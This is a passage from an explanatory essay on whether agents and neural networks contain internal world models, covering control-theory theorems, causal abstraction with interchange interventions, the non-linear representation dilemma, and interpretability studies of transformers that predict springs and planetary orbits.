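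The evidence so far is mixed. In Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment, Earth's gravity had less influence on how people ran than on when they pressed the button. Running and pressing could draw on separate sources, or on one stored value of gravity that the brain relies on more once the ball is out of sight. Even a shared source wouldn't show which steps the brain follows, since a physicist who computes the flight time first and one who goes straight to the landing distance both use the same g.

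### Theorems about internal models

The mapping argument lacks a proof that an agent needs an internal model to succeed. Several theorems seem to supply one, but they define "model" differently.

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the outcome depends on both the state and the response. They counted a regulator as good if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, which is all that "model" means in the theorem. A heating controller with a list of three outdoor temperatures and a setting for each could qualify, although it predicts nothing. So could a rule for running forward when the ball's image slows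 down and back when it speeds up. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to have any intermediate variables.

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, constrains the inside of the controller more tightly. It applies when a controller has to cancel a disturbance or follow a moving target with an error that eventually disappears, even if the properties of the system it controls change a little. The feedback loop must then contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the target's motion.

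Cruise control is a simple case. Suppose a steady hill slows a car by 1 metre per second every second, and the controller adds 0.5 metres per second per second of acceleration for each metre per second the car is below its set speed. The car settles at 2 metres per second too slow, where the extra acceleration exactly balances the hill. To remove the error, the controller needs a stored quantity that grows while the car is too slow and holds steady once the speed is right. This quantity ends up balancing the hill. It models the hill in the sense that, with no error to change it, it stays constant, as the slope does.

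For a target that moves like a ball without drag, the copy would have to be able to generate any motion with constant acceleration. It wouldn't have to contain the number 9.8, because the loop could use its own errors to adjust to the strength of gravity, as the cruise control adjusts to the steepness of the hill. This theorem limits the mapping, since the copy has to be present in the equations that govern the loop. But it covers only linear systems whose error must go to zero in the long run, whereas a catch is over in a few seconds and the fielder only has to be close enough at the end.

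Two recent theorems are about agents that cope with many situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions across a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, meaning an account of which variables affect which, and how. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the other variables that the payoff depends on. This assumption fits someone who names the landing spot better than it fits someone who runs there step by step. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment. This excludes policies like Chapman's rule, which works at any strength of gravity without a model of gravity.

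*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers agents that act over many steps and do nearly as well as possible at a large set of goals, including long sequences of smaller goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The paper proves that, under these conditions, anyone who can see the agent's choices can work out the approximate probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result.

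The method is to have the agent choose between two goals. It can try an action 100 times and aim for the result to occur at most 20 times, or more than 20 times. If the true probability is 0.3, a capable agent picks the second goal. As the threshold rises, the agent switches to the first goal at around 30, which reveals the probability. Longer sequences give more accurate estimates. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate goals need not reveal these probabilities at all. A fielder whose only goal is to catch the next ball has far too narrow a range of goals for the theorem to apply.

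Geiger and colleagues write that theorems such as Conant and Ashby's and the 2024 result narrow down what kinds of agent could succeed at a task, but by themselves don't restrict the mapping between the agent and the model. The theorems also don't specify how the agent's internal states encode the model. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation because its method uses only the agent's choices. It would recover the same probabilities from an agent that stores and plans with them as from one that looks up every choice in a table.

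## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Chalmers's test requires a separate part for each variable. Trained neural networks rarely have this, so researchers translate a network's activations before they look for the variables. Their conclusions depend on which translations they allow.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are matching or both are mismatched. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces are alike, but a pair of diamonds and a mismatched pair are not. A simple circuit can do this task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B2 is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B1 equals B2.

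A small hand-built network does the same job. Four units in its first layer calculate x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The outputs of the first two units add up to a, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The outputs of the last two add up to b, which follows the same rule for the second pair. The later layers calculate |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), again replacing a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means "alike", and anything higher means "not alike".

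To test whether the network carries out the circuit's algorithm, we run both on two inputs, the base and the source. We then run both on the base again, but give B2 its value from the source run. In the network, we do this by copying the source run's values for the last two units of the first layer. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

| Run | Input | B1, B2 | Circuit's answer | First layer | Network's output |
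|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | not alike | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | not alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| Base with the source's B2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | alike | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

After the swap, the circuit and the network give the same answer, one that neither gave in the original runs. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap of B1 and of B2. When the match is imperfect, researchers report the intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

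### Variables spread across units

B1 and B2 are harder to locate in networks that learn the task from examples. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others could not match them to any groups of single units in a trained network. They found both variables after rotating the space of activations, which means describing it by weighted sums of units.

The function that makes this translation is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that researchers can translate the activations, swap a value and translate back. Suppose two units hold 3 and 1 in the base run and 2 and 4 in the source run, and the variable we want is their sum. The map turns the base activations into a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source activations into a sum of 6 and a difference of −2. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which translate back to activations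 of 4 and 2. Copying either unit's activation directly from the source would have changed the difference as well.

Researchers usually find the map by training it. The standard method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure intervention accuracy on new swaps.

A map can also supply a step that the system itself lacks. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the pairs task. D1 stores whether the first pair matches, and D2 stores the final answer, which the circuit calculates directly from all four inputs and then outputs. The circuit never stores whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so we can translate D1 and D2 into D1 and "whether D1 equals D2". This translation is reversible, and it turns the second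 circuit into the first. After a swap, the reverse translation calculates the new D2 by comparing these two values.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that maps can do this in general. If researchers allow every reversible map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from actual runs. The proof makes five assumptions:

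1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
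5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. This may be surprising, since a network that only has to output "alike" or "not alike" could discard most details.

The proof relies on the fact that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every real number. The activation patterns that can occur in a layer during normal runs, however, can be listed. A map can therefore give each pattern new coordinates so that no two patterns share a value on any coordinate. The value of any one coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and so the input, from which one can look up any variable the algorithm computes.

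After a swap, one coordinate has the source's serial number and the others have the base's. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations, including ones from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, there are uncountably many of them, so a list can't use them all up. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare units to carry information about earlier variables forward.

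Building such a map would require knowing the algorithm's answer to every swap in advance, much as labelling Putnam's rock requires running the simulation first. The swaps then test the answers stored in the map, so they give no evidence about how the network reaches its own answers.

### Two readings of a catching network

Suppose a network is trained on a long list of simulated fly balls, all hit straight at a fielder and without drag. Its input is the fielder's distance from the bat and the first second of the fielder's view, including how large the ball looks. Its output is "forward", "back" or "stay". One algorithm for this task calculates the ball's position and speed, uses a stored value of gravity to predict the landing point, and compares that point with the fielder's position. Another follows Chapman's rule and checks only whether the ball's image is speeding up or slowing down.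 Without drag, the two algorithms give the same answer for every ball.

The predicting algorithm and Chapman's rule give different answers when we swap a value from one run into another. In the base run, the ball will land 61.2 metres from the bat and the fielder stands at 66.2 metres, so the answer is "forward". In the source run, the ball will land at 45.9 metres and the fielder is already there, so the answer is "stay". If we put the source's landing point into the base run, the predicting algorithm compares 45.9 with 66.2 and still returns "forward". If we instead put in the source's optical acceleration, which is zero, Chapman's rule returns "stay".

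If the network meets the five assumptions, it has one map under which it answers "forward" after the first swap, and another under which it answers "stay" after the second. The maps work for every other pair of balls too, so the network perfectly matches landing-point prediction under the first map and Chapman's rule under the second. With unrestricted maps, then, a perfect score shows only that the network is weakly equivalent to both algorithms, which we already knew from its answers.

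The theorem wouldn't apply if the two algorithms gave different outputs for even one ball on the list, because the network could then match at most one of them.

### Maps for networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of map, including linear maps, which rotate the activations as in the example above, and non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks.

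The first experiment used a version of the pairs task in which each object consists of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 units learned it almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in all three. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent intervention accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

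One algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Its only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, so a swap replaces that object and the algorithm then redoes the comparisons. The trained network had apparently kept the information that a map would need, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. But it had moved inputs with the same pattern of matches closer together. Before entering the network, the closest inputs with the same pattern were about twice as close to each other as the closest inputs with different patterns. In the first layer, they were about 20 times as close.

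Sutter and colleagues conclude that their non-linear map was probably too small to fit the complicated function in the proof. When they trained it on 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99 per cent of those right, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55 per cent right, even on the swaps used in training. Geiger and colleagues stress that such maps are hard to learn, which is true for this algorithm but not for the others.

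The next experiment used language models from Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone, but stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

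Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to do this. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly, down to 31 million weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

The largest model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted that well only later. Linear maps fitted well only as training advanced, and their fit improved roughly as the model's performance did.

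### Several readings of one network

On the pairs task, the linear maps suggested that the comparisons were easiest to find in the early layers, but the non-linear maps removed that difference. The 2026 paper *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes the related point that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, the agreement doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

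Other work has found that one network can be interpreted in several ways. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that when researchers look for the small group of components responsible for a behaviour, the group they find can change substantially if they use different but equivalent examples.

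Networks with the same behaviour can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that learned to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far was odd or even. All reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried this information, meaning that swapping the group had the right effect more than 90 per cent of the time. It had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The swaps could reveal these differences because they used the units themselves, without a trained map that could have supplied missing steps.

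*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that each network has a single ideal explanation, consisting of its own computations on the representations it has learned. On this view, a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs. Matching both is the right target for the catching network, but the theorem still applies. A landing point in metres can match a list of activations only under some translation, and we still have to decide which translations to accept.

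### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, partly because the next layer of a network computes weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use a quantity stored as such a sum.

Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether "P and Q" or "Q and R" is true, where each letter means that two of the inputs are equal. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately. The other works out Q and "P or R", which gives the same answer. They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and some to use the second. At the layer where training had put the variables, linear maps gave the correct algorithm an almost perfect score and the wrong one only about 75 or 65 per cent. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms almost perfect scores.

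This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish between algorithms, but the conditions were favorable because training had put each variable in its own set of units, where it was very easy to find with a linear map.

Networks sometimes learn to store information in other ways. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in the sequence in their size. If a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so a rotation couldn't separate them. Li and colleagues (2023) reported a non-linear representation of the board in a network trained on Othello, though Nanda and others later found a linear one. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables need more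 than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose one unit, n, makes the next verb singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Now add a unit, g, that is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and that nothing else in the model uses. The values of (g, n) might then be (−1, −0.5) for a sentence about one man and (1, −0.5) for a sentence about one woman.

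After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates of these activations are, up to scale, g + n and g − n. The man's values are −1.5 and −0.5, and the woman's are 0.5 and 1.5. If we replace the man's sum with the woman's, we get 0.5 and −0.5, which converts back to g = 0 and n = 0.5. The verb becomes plural, as though it depended on the subject's gender. The map has connected a unit that distinguishes the inputs to one that controls the output, although the model never connects them.

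The researchers found such connections, which they call parasite features, in real models. After they trained maps only slightly more flexible than rotations on Pythia-1b, swapping in a subject of the other gender shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. They proved that linear maps can create such connections whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

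Addition provides a less obvious case. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one to the tens, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a model stores the carry as a variable, swapping in the carry from the second sum should change its answer to the first sum from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map that produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights.

But deleting the two dimensions that the map had used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model barely needed them. With other maps, the same carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. Models can sometimes make up for a deleted part, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but together these results are strong evidence against the carry reading.

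The same could happen with the catching network. One direction in a layer might encode the flight time without affecting the answer, while another pushes the answer towards "back". A linear map could connect the two, making the network seem to use the flight time when it doesn't.

### Penalising complex maps

Researchers could instead allow every map but penalize complexity. The Pythia results give this idea some support, since the untrained models needed deeper maps than the trained ones. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same question came up about probes, where researchers proposed several measures of complexity and never settled on one.

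A penalty also doesn't help with parasite features, because their maps are simple. It also wouldn't be enough to forbid linear maps that magnify the activations, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does in its definition of a representation, because a rotation doesn't magnify them and would still be allowed.

### Predicting what the network does next

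Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map between them works, however contrived, because researchers can use the map to control the network. In this minimal sense, the catching network implements both of its algorithms, but this does not explain how it catches the ball.

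Geiger and colleagues argue that if an algorithm is a good explanation of a system, it should help us predict what the system will do in situations we haven't tested. Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, they should manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows straight away. If they fail, the explanation was wrong, however well it fitted the first set of answers. As evidence that this works for language models, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

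In the Pythia experiments, the maps for untrained models scored almost perfectly on sentences that were not in the maps' training data, but the names in those sentences were. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map for the untrained model with 410 million weights failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. Testing with new names therefore ruled out a reading of the untrained model that testing with new sentences alone had not.

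Even so, parasite features could pass such a test if the connection they rely on also holds for the new inputs. A safer test is to change the conditions, as the altered-gravity experiments did for people, without editing the activations directly.

For the catching network, we could make gravity 10 per cent stronger, so that a ball that used to land 61.2 metres from the bat lands at 55.7. A network that predicts the landing point using the old value of gravity will still put it at 61.2 metres, and will answer "back" for a fielder standing at 58 metres. A network that follows Chapman's rule will correctly answer "forward". Both readings fit the network's answers on the original balls perfectly, but they predict different answers for this one, so at most one of them can be right.

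"Forward" would rule out a predictor with a fixed value of gravity, but not one that estimates gravity from the view. "Back" would rule out Chapman's rule but would not prove that the network calculates the landing point, since the network could have memorised where balls that look a certain way tend to land.

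## A transformer that predicts an oscillating spring

A mass on a spring moves more simply than a fielder or a fly ball, and researchers have looked inside networks that predict its motion. Predicting its motion is also a case where continuing a pattern and solving an equation can be the same calculation, described in two ways.

### One calculation, two descriptions

Let x be the displacement of the mass from its resting point. The spring pulls the mass back with a force proportional to x, which gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. The constant ω sets how fast the mass swings back and forth, and a stiffer spring has a larger ω. Physicists call this system a simple harmonic oscillator. If nothing slows the mass down, its position traces a cosine curve that repeats every 2π/ω seconds.

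Suppose we record the position every Δt seconds. On any such curve, the positions one step before and one step after a given moment add up to 2cos(ωΔt) times the position at that moment. The next position is therefore

x(n+1) = 2cos(ωΔt) x(n) − x(n−1)

If ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, the multiplier, 2cos(0.5), is 1.7552. A mass released from rest at x = 1 has 1 and 0.8776 as its first two positions, so the rule gives 1.7552 × 0.8776 − 1, or 0.540, for the next. The solution of the equation of motion at one second is cos(1), also 0.540. The two agree at every later step because the rule is exact.

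Someone who had never heard of springs could find the rule in the numbers. Three positions in a row give the multiplier, (1 + 0.5403)/0.8776 = 1.755, which can be used with the last two positions to calculate the next one.

A falling ball without drag has a similar rule:

y(n+1) = 2y(n) − y(n−1) − gΔt²

For the ball with an upward speed of 20 metres per second, the heights at half-second intervals are 0, 8.775, 15.1 and 18.975 metres. The ball rises by 8.775 metres, then 6.325, then 3.875, each time 2.45 metres less than before. Subtracting 2.45 from the last rise gives the next one, 1.425 metres, and adding that to the last height gives 20.4 metres, the same height the projectile equations give.

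A network that applied the spring rule would be following a heuristic and producing the exact solution, like the catcher that stores the factor 0.618. We couldn't tell from its predictions which description fits better, but we might from the quantities it represents. If the interval between recordings changes to a quarter of a second, a procedure that stores ω and Δt separately can be given the new interval and immediately recalculate the multiplier as 1.938, while one that stores only the number 1.755 has to learn the new multiplier from new data.

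Changing ω midway does not show whether a procedure represents ω. Suppose the spring stiffens at one second, making ω 2. Half a second later the mass is at −0.062, while the old multiplier predicts 0.071. Any procedure that relies on past positions will make this mistake, whether or not it represents ω. A procedure that recalculates the multiplier from the last three positions will make a smaller mistake at the next step, because those positions span the change, and will then be exactly right. One that averages over the whole record will take longer to recover. The speed of recovery therefore depends on how much of the past a procedure uses, and we have to look inside the procedure to find out whether it represents ω.

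### Three candidate methods

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark made an early attempt to tell such methods apart inside a transformer. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on 5,000 simulated series of 65 steps, each with its own ω, Δt and starting point. The network received only the positions and velocities so far, not ω or Δt, and had to predict the next pair. It therefore had to infer from the earlier steps how that spring behaved. The networks also did well on values of ω outside the training range.

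Kantamneni and colleagues thought it unlikely that a transformer would use the cosine formula, so they considered three numerical methods. All three start from a two-by-two matrix, A, which turns position and velocity into their rates of change. The first row is (0, 1), because position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and the second is (−ω², 0), because velocity changes at a rate of −ω² times the position.

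The linear multistep method extrapolates from the rates of change at several recent steps. The Taylor expansion uses only the latest step, but adds the rate at which the rate of change is itself changing, and so on. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest position and velocity by a single matrix, written e^(AΔt), that carries them exactly one step forward:

next x = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v

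next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v

Each method has a characteristic intermediate variable. For the spring in the example, simple versions of the three methods give slightly different predictions for the position at one second, which should be 0.540:

| Method | Intermediate variable | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep, using two steps | AΔt | 0.518 |
| Taylor expansion, up to the third power | (AΔt)³ | 0.538 |
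| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) | 0.540 |

The approximate methods get much less accurate as the steps get longer. If Δt is 6 seconds, a mass released at x = 1 should be at 0.960, but the same Taylor expansion puts it at −17. The training data included steps as long as a full cycle, about 6.28 seconds for this spring, which is a reason to expect the transformer to use the exact method.

### Four criteria and what they showed

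The researchers first developed their tests on an easier task, in which a network sees pairs of numbers related by y = wx and has to predict y for a new x. A network can do this without computing w, the obvious intermediate variable. If y is 6 when x is 2, one can find y for x = 5 by calculating w = 3 and multiplying it by 5, or without w, by multiplying 6 by 5/2. Most of the larger networks encoded w in a form that a linear probe could read, while the smaller ones often didn't encode it.

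From this task they drew four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate variable from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the variable better also predict better.
3. The variable accounts for most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the variable inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. When the researchers tried to make all 25 networks on the easier task behave as though w were 0.5, they succeeded fully in four, partly in five and not at all in sixteen.

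For the spring, they replaced a layer's activations with activations rebuilt from one method's intermediate variable alone, and checked whether the network could still predict the motion. The results for a spring without damping were:

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
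| Largest share of a layer's variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

All three variables were present, and the matrix exponential did best on every test. The best replacements based on it also produced errors about ten times smaller than those based on the other two. It again worked best in a further test, in which the researchers changed Δt or ω, recalculated each variable and inserted the result to see whether the network would predict the motion of the altered spring.

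The replacement test was easy to pass, however. "Guessing" meant always predicting the average of the data, and 11 of the 25 networks beat that even when the variable came from a method that the researchers don't think the networks use.

### Three methods, one method or one set of numbers

Finding three intermediate variables in a network doesn't show that it runs three methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probing them for the other two variables. The scores came close to those from the real networks. They concluded that the networks probably use only the matrix exponential and that the other variables are by-products, though they could not rule out a mixture of methods.

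The by-products are unsurprising, because all three variables depend on the same two numbers, ω and Δt. Without damping, (AΔt)³ is AΔt multiplied by −(ωΔt)². When the steps are short, e^(AΔt) is close to AΔt with 1 added to each diagonal entry, so a linear probe that can read one can nearly read the other. A linear probe can tell the variables apart only when the steps are longer.

The same problem affects the winning method, the matrix exponential. The diagonal entries of its matrix are cos(ωΔt), half the multiplier in the two-position rule. Velocities follow that rule too, so a network could predict both position and velocity from the two previous values of each, and a probe for the matrix exponential would still find part of its target. The two-position rule was not among the three candidate methods.

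Changing one input could help show whether the network uses the matrix method or the two-position rule. Suppose the network has received enough of the series to compute a multiplier, and we change only the latest velocity, from −0.479 to −0.579. The matrix method's prediction for the next position then falls from 0.540 to 0.492. The two-position rule still predicts 0.540, because it doesn't use velocity to predict position.

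### Adding damping

Real springs lose energy, so their swings shrink. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on damped springs, the evidence for all three methods was much weaker. The best probe scores fell to 0.51 for the linear multistep method, 0.25 for the Taylor expansion and 0.54 for the matrix exponential. No variable explained more than 16 per cent of the variation in any layer, and all three together explained less than a quarter. The researchers reported no success rate for interventions in this case.

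They suggest that the networks may use a method outside their list, that the networks need less precision because the motion dies away, or that the damped matrices are harder to encode because more of their entries vary. They had also shortened the steps to at most a thirteenth of a cycle, which makes approximate methods more accurate but also makes the methods' variables more alike. With very light damping, the off-diagonal entries of AΔt and e^(AΔt) would differ by only about 4 per cent at the longest step. The near tie between 0.51 and 0.54 may therefore be due more to the similarity of the matrices than to how the network computes.

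A transformer trained only on springs that swing as they settle could also predict springs so heavily damped that they return to rest without swinging. This counts against a memorised formula, because the textbook solution uses cosines and sines in the first case and only exponentials in the second. Kantamneni and colleagues took it as a sign that the network uses a numerical method covering both cases. A rule that multiplies each of the last two positions by a constant and adds the results also covers both, because damping changes the constants but not the form of the rule.

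### What a single attention head can do

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) asked whether the smallest possible transformer could carry out the two-position rule. A transformer combines information from earlier steps through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average with positive weights that add up to 1. Their stripped-down network then multiplies this average by a single number to give the prediction, so both past positions must have multipliers of the same sign.

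They tested this on a lightly damped mass of 1 kilogram, recorded 25 times per second. With a stiff spring, the correct multipliers are about −0.4 and −0.98, and the network reproduced the motion, including its natural frequency. With a spring a quarter as stiff, the correct multipliers are about 1.2 and −0.98, and the network's output still oscillated, but not at the correct frequency. Adding a second attention head solved the problem, because the network could then add one average and subtract the other.

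The single head would also fail on the spring in the worked example, whose multipliers are 1.755 and −1. It would fail on any undamped spring recorded more than four times per cycle, because cos(ωΔt) is then positive and the two multipliers have opposite signs. Whether the network fails therefore depends on the recording rate as well as the spring. The result doesn't carry over directly to Kantamneni's networks, which also had only one head per layer but received velocities. Duthé and colleagues had also switched off the usual path that carries the latest position past the attention head, and this path would have allowed mixed signs.

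The next system had two masses joined by springs, which oscillate at two frequencies. A network given only one mass's past positions failed with three and succeeded with four. The pattern-continuing description predicts this, because its rule needs two past positions for each frequency.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can predict well without clearly representing the quantity that governs the motion. They trained transformers on the speed of a fluid at one point behind a cylinder, where the flow pattern depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Transformers with and without this number as an input both predicted the next speed accurately. But in those without it, the activations for different flows overlapped, and reconstructions of the whole flow from the activations had errors about 70 times larger.

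### Finding the matrix without finding ω

*Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a transformer could use the matrix exponential without solving the equation of motion. The paper studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, and shows that a simplified form of attention, used in this way, gradually fits the matrix that best carries each recorded state to the next. For the spring, that matrix is e^(AΔt). Two steps of the example are enough to determine it: (1, 0) goes to (0.878, −0.479), which goes to (0.540, −0.841). The procedure does not need ω, Δt or A. More repetitions gave more accurate matrices on linear systems that the networks had not seen.

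In one version, the network stores a prediction for each moment in the record and keeps correcting those predictions, instead of storing the matrix. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, so a researcher who expected the matrix to appear as a separate variable could miss that the network was, in effect, using it.

A transformer can also solve the equations explicitly. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) constructs one that estimates an equation's unknown parameters from noisy observations, first by a coarse search and then by gradual refinement, and that can also predict the trajectory. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on simple differential equations reached a mean squared error of about 0.0001,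 much larger than its numerical precision allowed. Outside the training range, the error rose to nearly 1, which wouldn't happen with an exact method for solving the equations.

### How forecasting networks continue a series

Large networks trained to forecast all kinds of data sometimes use a cruder method: they find the earlier stretch of data most like the latest one and copy what came next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) report in *Context parroting* that Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, often does this with chaotic systems. A program that only copied beat Chronos and several other leading models on a set of 135 such systems.

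For the spring recorded every half second, copying requires no multiplier, but it needs a long record to be accurate. Thirteen steps are slightly more than one cycle, so copying from 13 steps back gives errors of up to 0.22. Eighty-eight steps are almost exactly seven cycles, so copying from 88 steps back keeps the errors below 0.02. If the spring stiffened midway, copying would not work until the record included about a full cycle of the new motion, whereas the three-position procedure would recover after two wrong predictions.

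*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) reports evidence of a more sophisticated strategy in small transformers trained on one system and tested on another. These networks seem to use a run of past values to identify the system's current state, then estimate how likely each next state is from what followed similar states before. Both steps would use the past values directly, without estimating rates of change as the multistep and Taylor methods do. But the evidence comes largely from statistics of the networks' forecasts, and a different internal procedure could produce the same statistics.

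In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared what probes could read from nine forecasting models with what the models forecast. They made pairs of series that differed in one property, such as the frequency of an oscillation, and measured how much of the expected change appeared in the forecast. For frequency, the probes scored between 0.49 and 0.80, where 1 matches an ideal observer who knows the form of the equation, while the forecasts showed between 0.03 and 0.64 of the expected change. The gap was wider for some other properties, such as the slope of a straight trend. Eight of the nine models encoded the slope almost perfectly, yet in three of them the forecast moved the wrong way when the slope changed.

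Yang and colleagues could produce the correct change in the forecast by editing the activations, but those edits had almost nothing in common with how the activations changed when the input series changed. A successful edit may therefore rely on activations that the network never produces by itself, so meeting Kantamneni's fourth criterion is not conclusive.

In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on linear systems that switched to a new law at an unannounced moment. After the switch, the networks at first kept extrapolating the old motion, so their errors jumped, and they needed several steps to recover. Their errors closely tracked those of an ideal statistical predictor, which weights every possible switch time by how well it fits the data. That predictor estimates the one-step matrix directly, without computing a frequency.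 A network can therefore adapt to a new law about as well as the data allow without representing anything like ω.

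## A transformer that predicts planetary orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet orbiting one star, both accounts predict the same future positions but use different intermediate variables to calculate them.

### Kepler's procedure and Newton's

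Put the star at the origin and the planet at (x, y), a distance r away. Every point on the planet's ellipse satisfies

r + cx + dy = p

The number p sets the size of the orbit. The vector (c, d) points from the star to the orbit's closest point, and its length e is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. A Kepler-type procedure uses the past path:

1. Find c, d and p from past positions. Three positions are enough, because each gives one linear equation.
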